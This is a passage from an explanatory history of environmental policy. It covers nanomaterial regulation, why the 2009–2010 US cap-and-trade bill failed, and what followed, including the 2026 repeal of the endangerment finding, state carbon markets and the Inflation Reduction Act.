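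In January 2017 the EPA adopted a rule requiring companies that make or process nanoscale materials to report what they already know about production, uses, exposure and hazards. The rule does not require new tests, and most small companies are exempt. Congress had also amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016, and the EPA must now reach a decision about the risk of any new chemical before a company can sell it. Nanomaterials were among the reasons for this reform, but it applies to chemicals in general. The reform probably matters more than the reporting rule to a company with a new type of carbon nanotube, because the agency can require protective equipment or testing as a condition of approval.

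European rules go further, partly because elected politicians disagreed with the regulators. In 2008 the European Commission concluded that existing laws covered nanomaterials in principle. The European Parliament rejected this view the following year and asked for specific provisions. A new law on cosmetics then required companies to put "nano" after the names of nanomaterials on the label and, in many cases, to notify the Commission six months before selling a product. In July 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing this separate notice as part of a package to simplify chemicals law. Since 2013 France has also required companies to declare annually the nanomaterials they handle. The Commission decided against an EU-wide register and opened a public information website instead.

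All of these rules need a definition. Under the one that the Commission recommended in 2011 and revised in 2022, a material generally counts as "nano" if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres. Because the definition counts particles instead of weighing them, a powder can qualify even if larger particles make up nearly all of its mass. Suppose that half the particles in a powder are 50 nanometres wide and the other half are 1,000. Each large particle is 20 times wider than a small one and has 20³ = 8,000 times the volume, so the small particles make up only about 0.01% of the powder's mass. The American reporting rule also requires that a material have unique or novel properties because of its size, so the same powder might count in France but not in the United States.

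The strictest duty comes from amendments to REACH, the EU's main chemicals law. Since 1 January 2020, a company that registers a chemical has had to identify each nanoscale form, or group of similar forms, that it makes or imports. It must describe their size, shape and surface, and show that its safety data apply to them. Data on the ordinary form alone are no longer enough. The rule generally applies to companies that make or import at least one tonne of a chemical a year. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended something close to this in 2004, when far more politicians and journalists were paying attention.

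In *Too Enabling to Fail*, Surber (2025) is sceptical about the voluntary codes, standards and public consultations that surround these laws in Europe. He argues that the spread of these tools has increased uncertainty, and that the authorities now talk less about "responsible development" and more about "safe innovation". In his view, Europe's commitment to making nanotechnology both safe and profitable has become too large to abandon.

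Regulators can still take a nanoscale material off the market, but they tend to do it under laws that are not specific to nanotechnology. Food manufacturers used titanium dioxide for decades as a white colouring, E171, in sweets, chewing gum and sauces, and a substantial share of its particles are smaller than 100 nanometres. In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority reviewed studies that included nanoparticles and concluded that it could not rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned the colouring in 2022 under its law on food additives.

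## Cap-and-trade: why the 2009–2010 climate bill failed

Congress never came close to passing a law on the risks of nanotechnology, but in June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cap most of the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Thirteen months later the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up looking for the votes to pass anything like it. The campaign ended because opponents defeated the proposal. Climate scientists had not lowered their estimate of the danger, and power stations were still burning coal. People who took part still disagree about why the opponents won and whether a different campaign could have beaten them.

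### What a cap would cost, and who would notice

Suppose two power companies, A and B, each emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the government wants to cut their total from 200 tonnes to 160. A can cut up to 40 tonnes for $10 a tonne by switching some plants from coal to gas, but further cuts would be very expensive. B would have to spend $50 on each tonne it cut. If the government ordered both companies to cut 20 tonnes, A would spend $200 and B would spend $1,000.

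Under cap-and-trade, the government issues 160 permits for one tonne each and lets the firms trade them. If each firm gets 80, A can cut 40 tonnes for $400, keep 60 permits and sell the other 20 to B. At $30 a permit, A makes $200 after paying for its cuts, and B pays $600 for permits instead of $1,000 for cuts. Emissions still fall by 40 tonnes, but the cuts cost $400 in total instead of $1,200.

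The government can also sell the permits. At $30 each, A would spend $400 on cuts and $1,800 on 60 permits, and B would spend $3,000 on 100 permits. Reducing the pollution still costs $400, but the two firms now pay $5,200 and will try to recover it from their customers. The government receives the other $4,800, and how much households lose depends largely on what it does with that money.

The gap between $400 and $5,200 made the policy easy to attack. Theda Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* (2013) recounts that opponents renamed it "cap and tax" and told families it would cost them up to $3,100 a year. Republicans had got roughly that figure by dividing an MIT estimate of what all the permits might be worth by the number of households, which treated money like the $4,800 in the example as lost. The Congressional Budget Office put the net cost of the House bill in 2020 at about $175 per household.

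Supporters could correct the arithmetic, but they had little to offer in return for even $175. The benefit was a smaller rise in temperature decades later, which the whole world would share and which depended partly on China and India. The legislation did protect electricity customers, mostly by giving free permits to local distributors, but hardly anyone would have noticed this on their electricity bills. In May 2009 only 24% of Americans told the pollster Rasmussen that they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Mike Tidwell, a Maryland climate campaigner whose reply to Skocpol appeared on Daily Kos, thought the complexity put people off and that they saw no direct benefit to themselves.

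Some supporters also failed to see that a cost they considered small would seem large to other people. In the environmental magazine Grist, Skocpol recalled a Harvard supporter of carbon pricing who said it would "only raise electricity prices by $25 a month". She thought most families would find that far too much.

### An alliance built for bargaining

Environmentalists had good reason to think cap-and-trade could pass. In 1986 Fred Krupp, the new head of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), argued in the Wall Street Journal that environmentalists should work with business and use markets. A few years later he helped President George H. W. Bush's administration promote permit trading for the sulphur dioxide that causes acid rain. Congress adopted it in 1990 with large majorities, and emissions fell at a lower cost than expected.

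The Senate's record on carbon dioxide was less encouraging. In 2003 a bill from the Democrat Joe Lieberman and the Republican John McCain lost by 43 votes to 55, and a revised version lost by 38 to 60 in 2005. In 2008 a third bill got 48 votes to 36, but it needed 60 to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block most bills by refusing to end debate. Supporters pointed out that at least six absent senators would have backed the bill, but six more votes would have brought the total to only 54.

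The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), which went public in January 2007, was supposed to win Republican votes for a climate bill. Everyone knew that some Democrats from coal and oil states would vote against any cap, so the bill needed Republicans. USCAP brought together the heads of more than two dozen large companies and of national environmental organisations, including EDF and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Members paid $100,000 a year and sent their leaders to negotiate the details of a bill, such as how fast emissions would fall and which industries would get free permits. They assumed that Republicans listened to business and would support a bill that enough large companies backed.

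Skocpol thinks the bargaining favored companies from the start. A company could negotiate the best possible terms inside USCAP and still belong to a trade association that lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had staked their strategy on a deal, so they kept making concessions on free permits and on "offsets", which let a company pay for reductions elsewhere instead of cutting its own emissions.

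USCAP published its blueprint on 15 January 2009, five days before Barack Obama became president. By Kingdon's criteria, the policy window was wide open. Both presidential candidates had endorsed some form of cap-and-trade, Democrats controlled both houses, a detailed proposal existed, and Obama's first budget counted on revenue from selling permits. Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, two House Democrats, sponsored the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called Waxman–Markey. The House passed it on 26 June by 219 votes to 212. (Skocpol's report gives the date as 29 June.) Eight Republicans voted for the bill and 44 Democrats against, so it would have failed without the Republican votes.

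### Thirteen months without a Senate vote

When members of Congress went home for the summer, protesters from the Tea Party, a conservative movement that had started in February, filled their public meetings and shouted at Democrats who had voted for the climate bill or supported health reform. Well-funded advertising campaigns pressured senators, who would have to vote next. David Roberts, who covered the bill for Grist and wanted it to pass, later wrote that environmentalists had "cracked a beer and put their feet up" after the House vote. Clean Energy Works, the campaign meant to win over the public, was still getting organised. It eventually had about 200 organisers in 28 states and spent some $50 million on advertising.

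This was a counter-mobilisation, in which opponents organise in response to a policy campaign and may stay organised after it ends. The Tea Party was set off by a television commentator's rant against help for struggling mortgage holders, not by climate policy, and cap-and-trade was only one of its targets. But it gave the bill's established opponents local support they had lacked. About 900 local groups formed, and national organisations such as Americans for Prosperity, which the oil and chemicals billionaires Charles and David Koch helped to fund, supplied money and campaign material.

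Some Republican senators were still negotiating in early 2010. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina worked with Lieberman and the Democrat John Kerry on a compromise that would allow more offshore drilling to attract oil-state senators. On 20 April a BP drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, which made that concession much harder to offer. Graham withdrew a few days later, complaining that the Democrats planned to take up immigration first. Skocpol calls this complaint a pretext. McCain, once the bill's best hope, was facing a primary challenge from a conservative radio host and did not help.

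None of the other proposals, including one that covered only electricity companies, had much of a coalition behind it. On 22 July Reid announced that he did not have the votes. The Senate never voted on a cap in that Congress, so nobody knows exactly how far short of 60 votes it was.

### Skocpol's explanation

The Rockefeller Family Fund, which supports environmental causes, commissioned Skocpol to find out why the bill failed. She argues that USCAP's strategy depended on Republican votes that were no longer available, and that its members had no popular base to fall back on without them.

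Skocpol's main evidence on the Republicans comes from the League of Conservation Voters, which scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on environmental votes. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican was 24 points in 1970 and 29 in 1990. It reached 63.5 by 2000 and 73.5 by 2010. Republican voters moved much less. In a long-running survey, the two parties' supporters were usually ten to fifteen points apart on whether the country spent too little on the environment. Skocpol concludes that politicians were responding to donors, industry and conservative think tanks rather than their voters. She cites a study that linked 130 of 141 books sceptical of environmental claims to such think tanks.

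She sees 2006 and 2007 as the turning point for Republican voters. Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* and a major United Nations report on climate science drew wide attention, and the share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in March 2007. If Republican voters had continued in that direction, some of their senators might have followed. But Fox News ran 39 stories on climate change in 2006 and 190 in 2007, and from early that February most of them attacked the science or the people promoting it. Scepticism then rose sharply among Republicans. In her account, the Tea Party ended the remaining chance of Republican support by threatening a primary challenge against any Republican who compromised.

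The long-term trend in the League's scores is hard to dispute, but some of the other evidence is weaker. Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013) makes the case about Fox cautiously, describing a media campaign that "coincided with a shift in views among Republican voters". Skocpol relies on a statistical study of public concern from 2002 to 2010 that found no independent effect of media coverage. In that study, politicians' statements and votes mattered most, although the media carried the statements. She also cites McCain's very low scores in 2007 and 2008 as evidence that he had abandoned the cause, but the League counts a missed vote as a vote against the environment, and McCain was away campaigning for president for much of that time.

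Senator Bob Bennett of Utah and Representative Bob Inglis of South Carolina had both lost their party's nomination by the end of June 2010, early enough to frighten other Republicans. Mike Castle of Delaware, who had voted for Waxman–Markey, did not lose his primary until September. His defeat was a warning to future legislators, but it cannot have influenced the Senate in July.

Skocpol also describes how insiders wrote the law while pollsters and advertisers tried to make the public feel generally favourable. The advertisements promised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security" and said almost nothing about the bill. They sought agreement but did little to make the issue matter more to people. Environmentalists had national polls showing majorities on their side and, in Roberts' words, "mistook these poll results for constituencies".

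### The health-reform comparison

Skocpol's most original evidence is a comparison with health reform. The same president and Congress took up both issues during the same recession, and the Affordable Care Act became law in March 2010.

| | Health reform | Cap-and-trade |
|---|---|---|
| Model from the past | The failure of 1993–94, to avoid | The acid-rain success of 1990, to repeat |
| Main new coalition | Unions, consumer groups and community groups | Companies and national environmental organisations |
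| Work outside Washington | Pressing legislators in their own districts | Mostly advertising and media events |
| Spending on that work | About $47 million over two years | $80–100 million a year by Gore's group alone, on its wider climate campaign |
| House Republicans in favour | One in November 2009, none in March 2010 | Eight |
| Outcome in the Senate | Passed on 24 December 2009 | Never came to a vote |

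The coalition on the health side was Health Care for America Now (HCAN). Its members agreed on a list of demands and organised in dozens of states before Obama took office. Their top demand was the "public option", a government insurance plan that would compete with private ones. In January 2010 the Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat when the Republican Scott Brown won a special election in Massachusetts, and both bills were in serious trouble. HCAN dropped the public option and kept pressing House Democrats to pass the rest of the health bill. Nobody could do the same for the climate bill. Groups to the left of USCAP, such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, thought it gave too much to polluters, and by the spring they were opposing the drafts.

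The comparison is fairly good evidence that money was not the main problem, but weaker evidence that an organisation like HCAN would have saved the climate bill. HCAN's job was to keep Democrats in line, and Democrats alone could pass health reform. The climate bill needed Republicans, and it is hard to see why unions and community groups would have persuaded them. Roberts made this objection, and Legal Planet's *The future of climate politics (Pt. 1)* repeats it, asking why a movement of "lefty environmentalists and Democrats" would persuade a hostile party to relent.

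Health reform was also further along than the climate bill when Brown won. The Senate had already passed its health bill with 60 votes, so the House could accept that bill as it stood. The Senate could then make changes through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. The Senate had not passed a climate bill that the House could accept in the same way.

It is also uncertain how much HCAN achieved. Skocpol and a colleague interviewed people who had worked on the health bill in Washington, and those on the Senate side dismissed HCAN's efforts. Her account of the organisation draws heavily on a book by the man who ran it and on an evaluation written for its largest funder. A reply in Time went further, arguing that health reform was also an insider bargain, and that it passed because the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, insisted on it and Democrats decided that failing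 after a year of fighting would be worse. The reply may underrate the pressure on nervous House members from their districts, but Skocpol cannot show that the bill would have died without that pressure.

### The recession, the president and the Senate

Many of the campaigners blame the recession. Unemployment reached 10% in October 2009, which made it a terrible time to propose raising energy prices. Skocpol drew on a study by Judith Layzer of MIT subtitled *How the Recession Stalled Obama's Clean Energy Agenda*, and Roberts thinks the bill would have passed if the recession had come at another time. Skocpol answers that health reform passed in the same economy, and that public concern about the climate began to fall in mid-2007, before the recession started. This is a good answer to the claim that no large reform could have passed, but the recession did not affect the two bills equally.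 Workers afraid of losing their jobs had more reason to want guaranteed health insurance, but also more reason to worry about their electricity bills. The recession probably did more damage to cap-and-trade than Skocpol allows, even if it was not enough to defeat the bill alone.

Others blame Obama for putting health reform first. Eric Pooley, a journalist who wrote a book about the climate campaign and then went to work for EDF, writes in his Grist reply that the climate bill was "a collateral casualty" of that choice. He argues that only a president could have brought the public into a private negotiation. The Democrats and their allies also held 60 Senate seats for only a few months, and they used that majority for health reform.

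Skocpol found that health reformers had made the same complaints about Obama's passivity, yet their bill passed. The White House had also helped round up the last House votes for Waxman–Markey months before it did so for health reform. When climate campaigners asked for more, Obama's chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them "to get me some Republicans". He was right that they were needed, because even with 60 Senate seats the Democrats could not have passed a cap without Republican help. A president who had put climate first might have got an earlier Senate vote, but the bill would probably still have failed.

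The most convincing rival explanation combines Senate rules and geography. Democratic senators from West Virginia, Louisiana and North Dakota represented people whose jobs or cheap electricity depended on coal, oil or gas. In Legal Planet's *Theda Skocpol on Federal Carbon Policy* (2013), the economist Matthew Kahn cites his own research showing that conservative House members from poor, high-carbon districts do not vote for carbon regulation. Another difference between the two campaigns is that health reform faced the same 60-vote rule, but its costs did not fall as heavily on particular states.

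In April 2009, the Senate adopted a Republican proposal to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation, and more than two dozen Democrats voted for it. Those Democrats evidently did not want a simple majority to decide the matter. Joe Romm, a blogger at the Center for American Progress, nevertheless insisted that 51 senators supported the bill and that Obama could have made Congress use reconciliation.

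Skocpol accepts most of this. She calls the failure "quite unsurprising" given the 60-vote rule and the regional split among Democrats. The two explanations are compatible. The regional split meant the bill needed Republican votes, and in her account it got none because the Republican Party had hardened. They differ on whether the campaigners made a mistake. Slow Boring's *What is the climate left doing?* cites lobbying research that found defenders of the status quo nearly always win in Congress, because they can block a bill at so many points. A campaign that narrowly fails may therefore have done nothing wrong. The article adds that this doesn't help a foundation decide what to fund, and that climate funders turned to Skocpol's analysis instead.

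### Whether USCAP was the mistake

Pooley defends USCAP as one part of a larger plan. He says it broke corporate America's "de facto veto" over climate legislation and did more than anything else to get the bill through the House, but nobody expected it to carry the Senate. Unions, religious groups and veterans were supposed to supply outside pressure, but those alliances turned out to be weak. Some environmental groups with large networks of local members stayed out because they disliked the bill. There was also no time to build a movement, since everyone knew the favourable politics of 2009 would not last. He sees the failure as one of "execution, not strategy".

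He worked for the organisation that had led the strategy, so he is hardly neutral, but his point about time is strong. A campaigner who expects a policy window to close in two years cannot spend five years on local organising. Bill McKibben, the founder of the climate campaign group 350.org, also thought the insider route had been "worth a try". He blamed the oil companies, which found they could block even a modest law, and said in his reply in Grist that green lobbyists had no way to hurt or reward a senator. Romm, also in Grist, assigned 60% of the blame to the opponents of action and 30% to the media. Skocpol could reply that politics always involves opponents and that a strategy has to plan for them. Pooley concedes that the campaigners had no plan for the Tea Party.

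Skocpol suggests building a future campaign around "cap and dividend", in which the government would sell all the permits and send most of the money back in equal payments to every citizen. In the earlier example, households would get most of the $4,800 and would know they were getting it. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, introduced such a bill in the Senate in December 2009. It was 39 pages long, compared with more than a thousand for the cap-and-trade bill, and would have paid a family of four about $1,100 a year.

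Cap and dividend would have made the benefit much easier to see. Skocpol does not claim that it could have passed in 2010, and there is little reason to think it could have. *Is Cap and Trade To Blame for the Death of the Climate* (Mother Jones, 2010) warned against assuming that the policy a writer likes best would also have won, and argued that cap-and-trade was the only federal climate policy with any chance that year. The Rockefeller Family Fund, Skocpol's sponsor, had spent about $1 million encouraging state groups to work on cap and dividend. Skocpol reports this in her notes and says that the fund left the conclusions entirely to her, but it already favoured the policy she recommends.

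### A mass cause and an elite campaign

Climate change fits awkwardly among technology scares because coal and oil were old industries and because concern about the climate had a mass movement behind it. About twenty million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in 1970, and environmental organisations had large memberships long before anyone proposed a carbon cap. The biologists at Asilomar and the critics of nanotechnology had no comparable movement.

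But much less of that support was behind this bill than the numbers suggest. According to Sierra's *A People's History of the Inflation Reduction Act*, environmental groups were slow to take up climate change in the 1990s. By then the big national organisations consisted largely of lawyers, scientists and lobbyists, and their members mostly sent money. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* describes a symposium on Skocpol's report where the president of the League of Conservation Voters said public support was "there, but it is not at the top of the list". In 2008, EDF's own research found that people cared more about jobs, petrol prices and their families than about the climate.

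The campaign for cap-and-trade can fairly be called elite-driven, since ordinary members of environmental groups had little to do with designing the bill or trying to pass it. The same is not true of environmentalism as a whole. The episode shows how a bargain among elites can fail when it would impose visible costs on millions of people and its opponents have both money and a popular following. It shows almost nothing about how experts judge an unfamiliar hazard, because climate science was well established by 2009.

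## What survived the defeat of cap-and-trade

The Waxman–Markey bill would have created a national carbon market, removed some of the EPA's powers to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, and suspended state carbon caps from 2012 to 2017. When the Senate gave up on cap-and-trade in July 2010, the federal powers and the state markets both stayed in place. The bill's supporters had created neither, and both lasted partly because the bill failed.

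Sixteen years later, the Trump administration had renounced most of the federal powers, while California and the north-eastern states were tightening their carbon markets.

### The Clean Air Act

The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that contributes to air pollution likely to "endanger public health or welfare". Environmental groups asked the agency in 1999 to set such standards for greenhouse gases. It refused in 2003, saying that the act dealt with local pollution and that regulating these gases would be unwise in any case. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected both reasons by five votes to four in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026) explains that the ruling left the agency with a scientific question. It could decline to regulate only if it found that the gases did not contribute to climate change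 or had a reasonable explanation for not deciding.

In December 2009, while senators were still negotiating over a cap, the Obama administration's Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that six greenhouse gases, including carbon dioxide and methane, threaten health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" imposed no restrictions itself, but it required the EPA to write rules. The agency issued three within six months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA to Revisit Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*. They covered cars, light trucks and some large stationary sources such as power plants. Opponents challenged the finding and all three rules in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which rejected their arguments against the finding.

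The vehicle standards lasted and got stricter. Rules for power plants fared much worse in court. Obama's Clean Power Plan of 2015 aimed to cut the industry's carbon dioxide emissions to 32% below their 2005 level by 2030, largely by shifting generation from coal to gas and renewables. The Supreme Court suspended the plan before it took effect, and ruled in 2022 that Congress had not authorised that approach. Power-plant emissions nevertheless fell past the 2030 target by 2019, mostly because gas and renewables had become cheaper, so it is hard to credit the Clean Air Act with most of the fall.

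President Biden's EPA tried again in 2024 with standards based on capturing 90% of the carbon dioxide from many coal plants and new gas plants. KSL's *Trump administration removes climate pollution limits on power plants* reports that the agency expected the rule to bring the industry's emissions 75% below their 2005 peak. This would have been a large cut, because power plants produce nearly a quarter of the country's climate pollution.

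### The repeal of the endangerment finding

In February 2026 the EPA withdrew the endangerment finding and all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles from the 2012 model year onward. The agency claimed this would save more than $1.3 trillion, according to the AASHTO Journal's *EPA Withdraws 2009-Era GHG ‘Endangerment Finding’*. The repeal took effect on 20 April.

EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) gives three main reasons for the repeal. The agency now reads the Clean Air Act as covering only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It also argues that Congress must explicitly authorise such an important policy. Finally, it argues that even eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would affect the climate too little to justify the cost. In 2009 the agency calculated that these vehicles produced 4.3% of the world's greenhouse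 gas emissions.

The EPA had proposed a fourth reason, that climate science was too uncertain, but dropped it from the final rule. The proposal had relied on a report by five scientists chosen by the Department of Energy. EDF and another group sued over the panel, and in January 2026 a federal court found that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's timeline. Because the EPA dropped the uncertainty argument, the government did not formally defend the repeal by saying that the estimated risk had fallen, although Kranz and colleagues point out that the "too little difference" argument still depends on a scientific judgement.

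The first reason is close to the one the Supreme Court rejected in 2007, and some people who agree with it still expect trouble in court. A contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, had drafted a brief making the same argument about the statute. Yet his post *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) calls the agency's attempts to get around the 2007 ruling "wholly unpersuasive", because the Court rarely reverses its own reading of a law and leaves Congress to correct any mistake. But the EPA can point to more recent rulings that narrowed agencies' powers. All five justices in the 2007 majority have also left the Court, which makes the precedent less secure than it looks.

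Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued on the day the agency published the repeal. They included EDF and the Natural Resources Defense Council, both former USCAP members (Mondaq, *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*). About two dozen states followed in March. Several of the challengers then asked the court to wait while the EPA considered their complaint that it had added new climate modelling after the public comment period closed (Climate Litigation Database, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*). On 5 October the D.C. Circuit refused a group of young people's request to suspend the repeal during the case (Lotshaw 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*), so the repeal remains in force for now. If the courts accept that the Clean Air Act gives the agency no authority over greenhouse gases, a future president would need a new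 law to restore the rules.

The power-plant standards are also being repealed, but more slowly. On 14 September 2026 the EPA repealed most of the 2024 standards, effective 16 November. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) explains that the agency relied mainly on cost and feasibility, so a court could uphold this repeal without deciding whether the Clean Air Act covers climate change. Some standards for new plants remain, but the agency has proposed to repeal those too.

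EPA (2026) estimates savings of up to $310 billion from the September repeal but only $370 million over 20 years from the second proposal, so the remaining standards evidently cost the industry very little. The second proposal matters mainly because it would withdraw the findings that support any regulation of power plants' greenhouse gases. A group of states and cities led by New York challenged the September repeal on 1 October (Setty 2026, *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*).

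### The stimulus money

Congress had already approved money for clean energy before the House voted on cap-and-trade. The Obama administration counted about $90 billion of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of February 2009 as clean energy spending, including money for home insulation, electricity grids, railways and renewable power. Climate campaigners welcomed the act, but Congress passed it to create jobs in response to the recession.

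One of the most useful parts of the 2009 stimulus was a cash grant that kept the wind and solar industry building through the recession. Developers often owed too little tax to use their tax credits, so they brought in banks that could use them. After the financial crisis, many banks had no profits to tax in 2009 and stopped investing. The stimulus let developers take the grant instead of the credits, and it usually covered 30% of a project's cost.

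The loan guarantees are better remembered because of Solyndra, a solar manufacturer that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a $535 million federal loan. Republicans cited it for years as proof that the government should not back energy companies. But by late 2014, the Department of Energy reported that interest from its energy loans had slightly exceeded its losses.

Nearly all the stimulus money was temporary and ran out long ago, but some of the organisations it funded have lasted longer. Congress had authorised ARPA-E, an agency for risky energy research, in 2007, and the stimulus gave it its first real budget. The Energy Department's loan office also survived, and in 2025 Congress gave it new work labelled "energy dominance", which includes support for fossil fuels. Peters and Hogwood would see this as a case of an organisation outliving the policy that had expanded it.

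### State and regional carbon markets

The first compulsory carbon market in the United States, the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), was running before Waxman–Markey reached the House floor. New York's Republican governor, George Pataki, proposed it, and seven north-eastern states agreed to it in 2005. Its cap took effect in January 2009 and covered power plants in ten states. Another Republican governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, signed the 2006 climate law behind California's market, which began to limit emissions in 2013.

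The national backlash affected these programmes too. It was evidently strong enough to stop new markets in many states but not to close California's. California had planned a western market with six other states, but all six had withdrawn by the end of 2011. A similar market planned for the Midwest never started. Governor Chris Christie took New Jersey out of RGGI, and the state did not return until 2020. In California, oil companies paid for much of the campaign for a ballot measure to suspend the 2006 law. Voters rejected the measure in November 2010 by about 62% to 38%, less than four months after Reid had given up in the Senate.

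The RGGI states also had to correct their first cap, which they had set too high, at 188 million short tons. The plants turned out to emit far less, so permits were cheap and the cap did little to reduce emissions. The cap fell to 165 million when New Jersey left, and in 2014 the remaining states cut it by 45%, to 91 million. In July 2025 they agreed to lower it in steps from about 70 million in 2027 to under 20 million in 2033. They could make these changes through a regular review and their own regulations, without a new act of Congress.

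Membership is still the weak point of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative. Virginia joined in 2021 and left at the end of 2023 under a Republican governor. Pennsylvania adopted rules to join, spent years in court over them and never took part. Its Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, gave up the plan in November 2025 to end a budget dispute with Republican legislators.

California has gone further, with a market that covers roughly three-quarters of the state's emissions, including those from transport fuel, and has raised around $30 billion for the state. Households also get some of the value of the permits back as a credit on their utility bills, a small version of the national dividend Skocpol wanted. In September 2025 the legislature extended the programme from 2030 to 2045. Washington State started its own market in 2023, and the next year 62% of its voters rejected a proposal to abolish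 it.

Together, the three programmes limit about 6% of national greenhouse gas emissions, based on a rough calculation from their caps. Waxman–Markey would have covered about 85%. The markets are durable, but they have not come close to replacing a federal law, and they exist mostly in states that already used relatively little coal.

The federal government may still try to preempt state carbon caps. In April 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to act against state climate laws that burden energy producers, and he criticised California's carbon cap by name in the order. In his first term the government sued over the link between California's carbon market and Quebec's, and lost in a federal district court in 2020.

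### How far the parties moved

In a 2013 report, Skocpol calls the end of the campaign "a watershed not an interruption" and argues that the attempt to pass a cap did much to provoke its opponents and left them better organised for later fights. The order of events partly supports this, but Republicans had begun turning against cap-and-trade earlier. Mitt Romney, for instance, had been open to it as governor of Massachusetts but turned against it during the 2008 primaries.

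Surveys show the same pattern among Republican voters. In January 2007, 62% told the Pew Research Center that there was solid evidence the earth was warming. That share fell to 49% in April 2008 and 35% in October 2009. About half of the drop came before Obama was elected or anyone introduced Waxman–Markey. The rest coincided with the recession, a new Democratic president and the House vote, and the polls cannot show how much each contributed. By October 2012 the figure had recovered to 48%.

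Support among Republican legislators did not recover as it did among their voters. In June 2010, six weeks before Reid gave up, all 41 Republican senators voted to overturn the endangerment finding, but the attempt failed 47 to 53. In April 2011 the House, now under Republican control, voted 255 to 172 to end the EPA's authority over greenhouse gases. No Republican voted against the bill, although five of the eight who had supported Waxman–Markey were still in the House. A similar proposal got 50 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate.

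These votes make the change look slightly larger than it was. A senator could support a cap and still object to an agency regulating the whole economy under a law from 1970, and a few Republicans said so. But the party did not offer another national plan to limit carbon dioxide, and proposing one became risky for a Republican over time. In 2008, Americans for Prosperity had begun asking politicians to sign a pledge against any climate law that raised government revenue. By 2013, more than 400 officeholders had signed.

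The campaign seems to have given a target to a shift that was already under way. It probably made the shift harder to reverse, because primary opponents could now use a vote for cap-and-trade against a legislator. Democrats moved as well. By 2020, 78% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans told Pew that climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress.

Republicans could still accept a cap when industry wanted one. In December 2020 Congress ordered an 85% reduction in hydrofluorocarbons, the powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, and Trump signed the law. It uses tradable allowances, so it is technically a form of cap-and-trade. American chemical companies lobbied for it because they had substitutes ready to sell and expected to profit. The lasting opposition was to limits on fossil fuels.

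### From bargaining to mass campaigns

USCAP did not survive long. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left in February 2010, and the partnership lost its purpose when the bill failed. Its model of private bargaining also lost much of its appeal.

In her 2013 article for Grist, Skocpol worried that the big environmental organisations would go back to writing reports and asking the EPA for regulations. She wanted alliances with unions, churches and community groups, ready for the next opening in Congress, which she thought might come in 2017. She also doubted that severe weather would win over the public, because people who were not already convinced would not see a storm as a sign of global warming.

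In 2011 McKibben and others organised two weeks of sit-ins outside the White House against Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline for Canadian oil, and the police arrested over 1,200 people. A pipeline was a much easier target than a market in permits, because a president could stop it with one decision. Obama rejected Keystone XL in 2015, Trump revived it, and Biden cancelled it in 2021. In September 2014 organisers counted more than 300,000 people at a climate march in New York, including members of unions and neighbourhood groups.

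The Sunrise Movement, a youth organisation founded in 2017, directed this energy towards the Democratic Party. Its members occupied Nancy Pelosi's office in November 2018 to demand a Green New Deal. Three months later Edward Markey, co-author of the failed 2009 bill, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a resolution under that name. It called for jobs, public investment and a rapid end to emissions, and did not mention a carbon price. The non-binding resolution never passed, but most of the main candidates for the 2020 Democratic nomination endorsed it, and Biden ran on a $2 trillion plan for clean energy and infrastructure.

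This part of the legacy is hard to measure because it consists of people and expectations within one party. It is also less secure than a law or an office with a budget. McKibben's organisation, 350.org, said in November 2025 that it would temporarily suspend its US work because its income had fallen.

### The Inflation Reduction Act and its partial reversal

The next major federal climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022, paid companies and households to use clean energy. A company that built a $100 million solar farm and met the law's rules on wages and apprenticeships could take $30 million off its tax bill or sell the credit to another firm. The law spread the cost over all taxpayers and did not have to raise anyone's electricity bill. People who lived near the new factories and solar farms could also see what the law had paid for.

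Subsidies solved the political problem of the gap between $400 and $5,200 in the earlier example of two power companies. But they also pay for projects that companies would have built anyway, and they do not directly discourage anyone from burning coal. Most of the credits had no overall limit, so their cost was uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office first expected the energy and climate provisions to cost about $390 billion over ten years, and several later estimates were at least twice as high. Independent modellers thought the law would help bring national emissions to around 40% below their 2005 level by 2030, compared with about 30% without it.

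In July 2025 Trump signed a tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that cut this support by roughly half a trillion dollars over ten years. It treated different technologies very differently:

| Measure in the 2022 law | Position after the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| Credit for buying an electric car | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Credit for homeowners who buy solar panels | Ended on 31 December 2025 |
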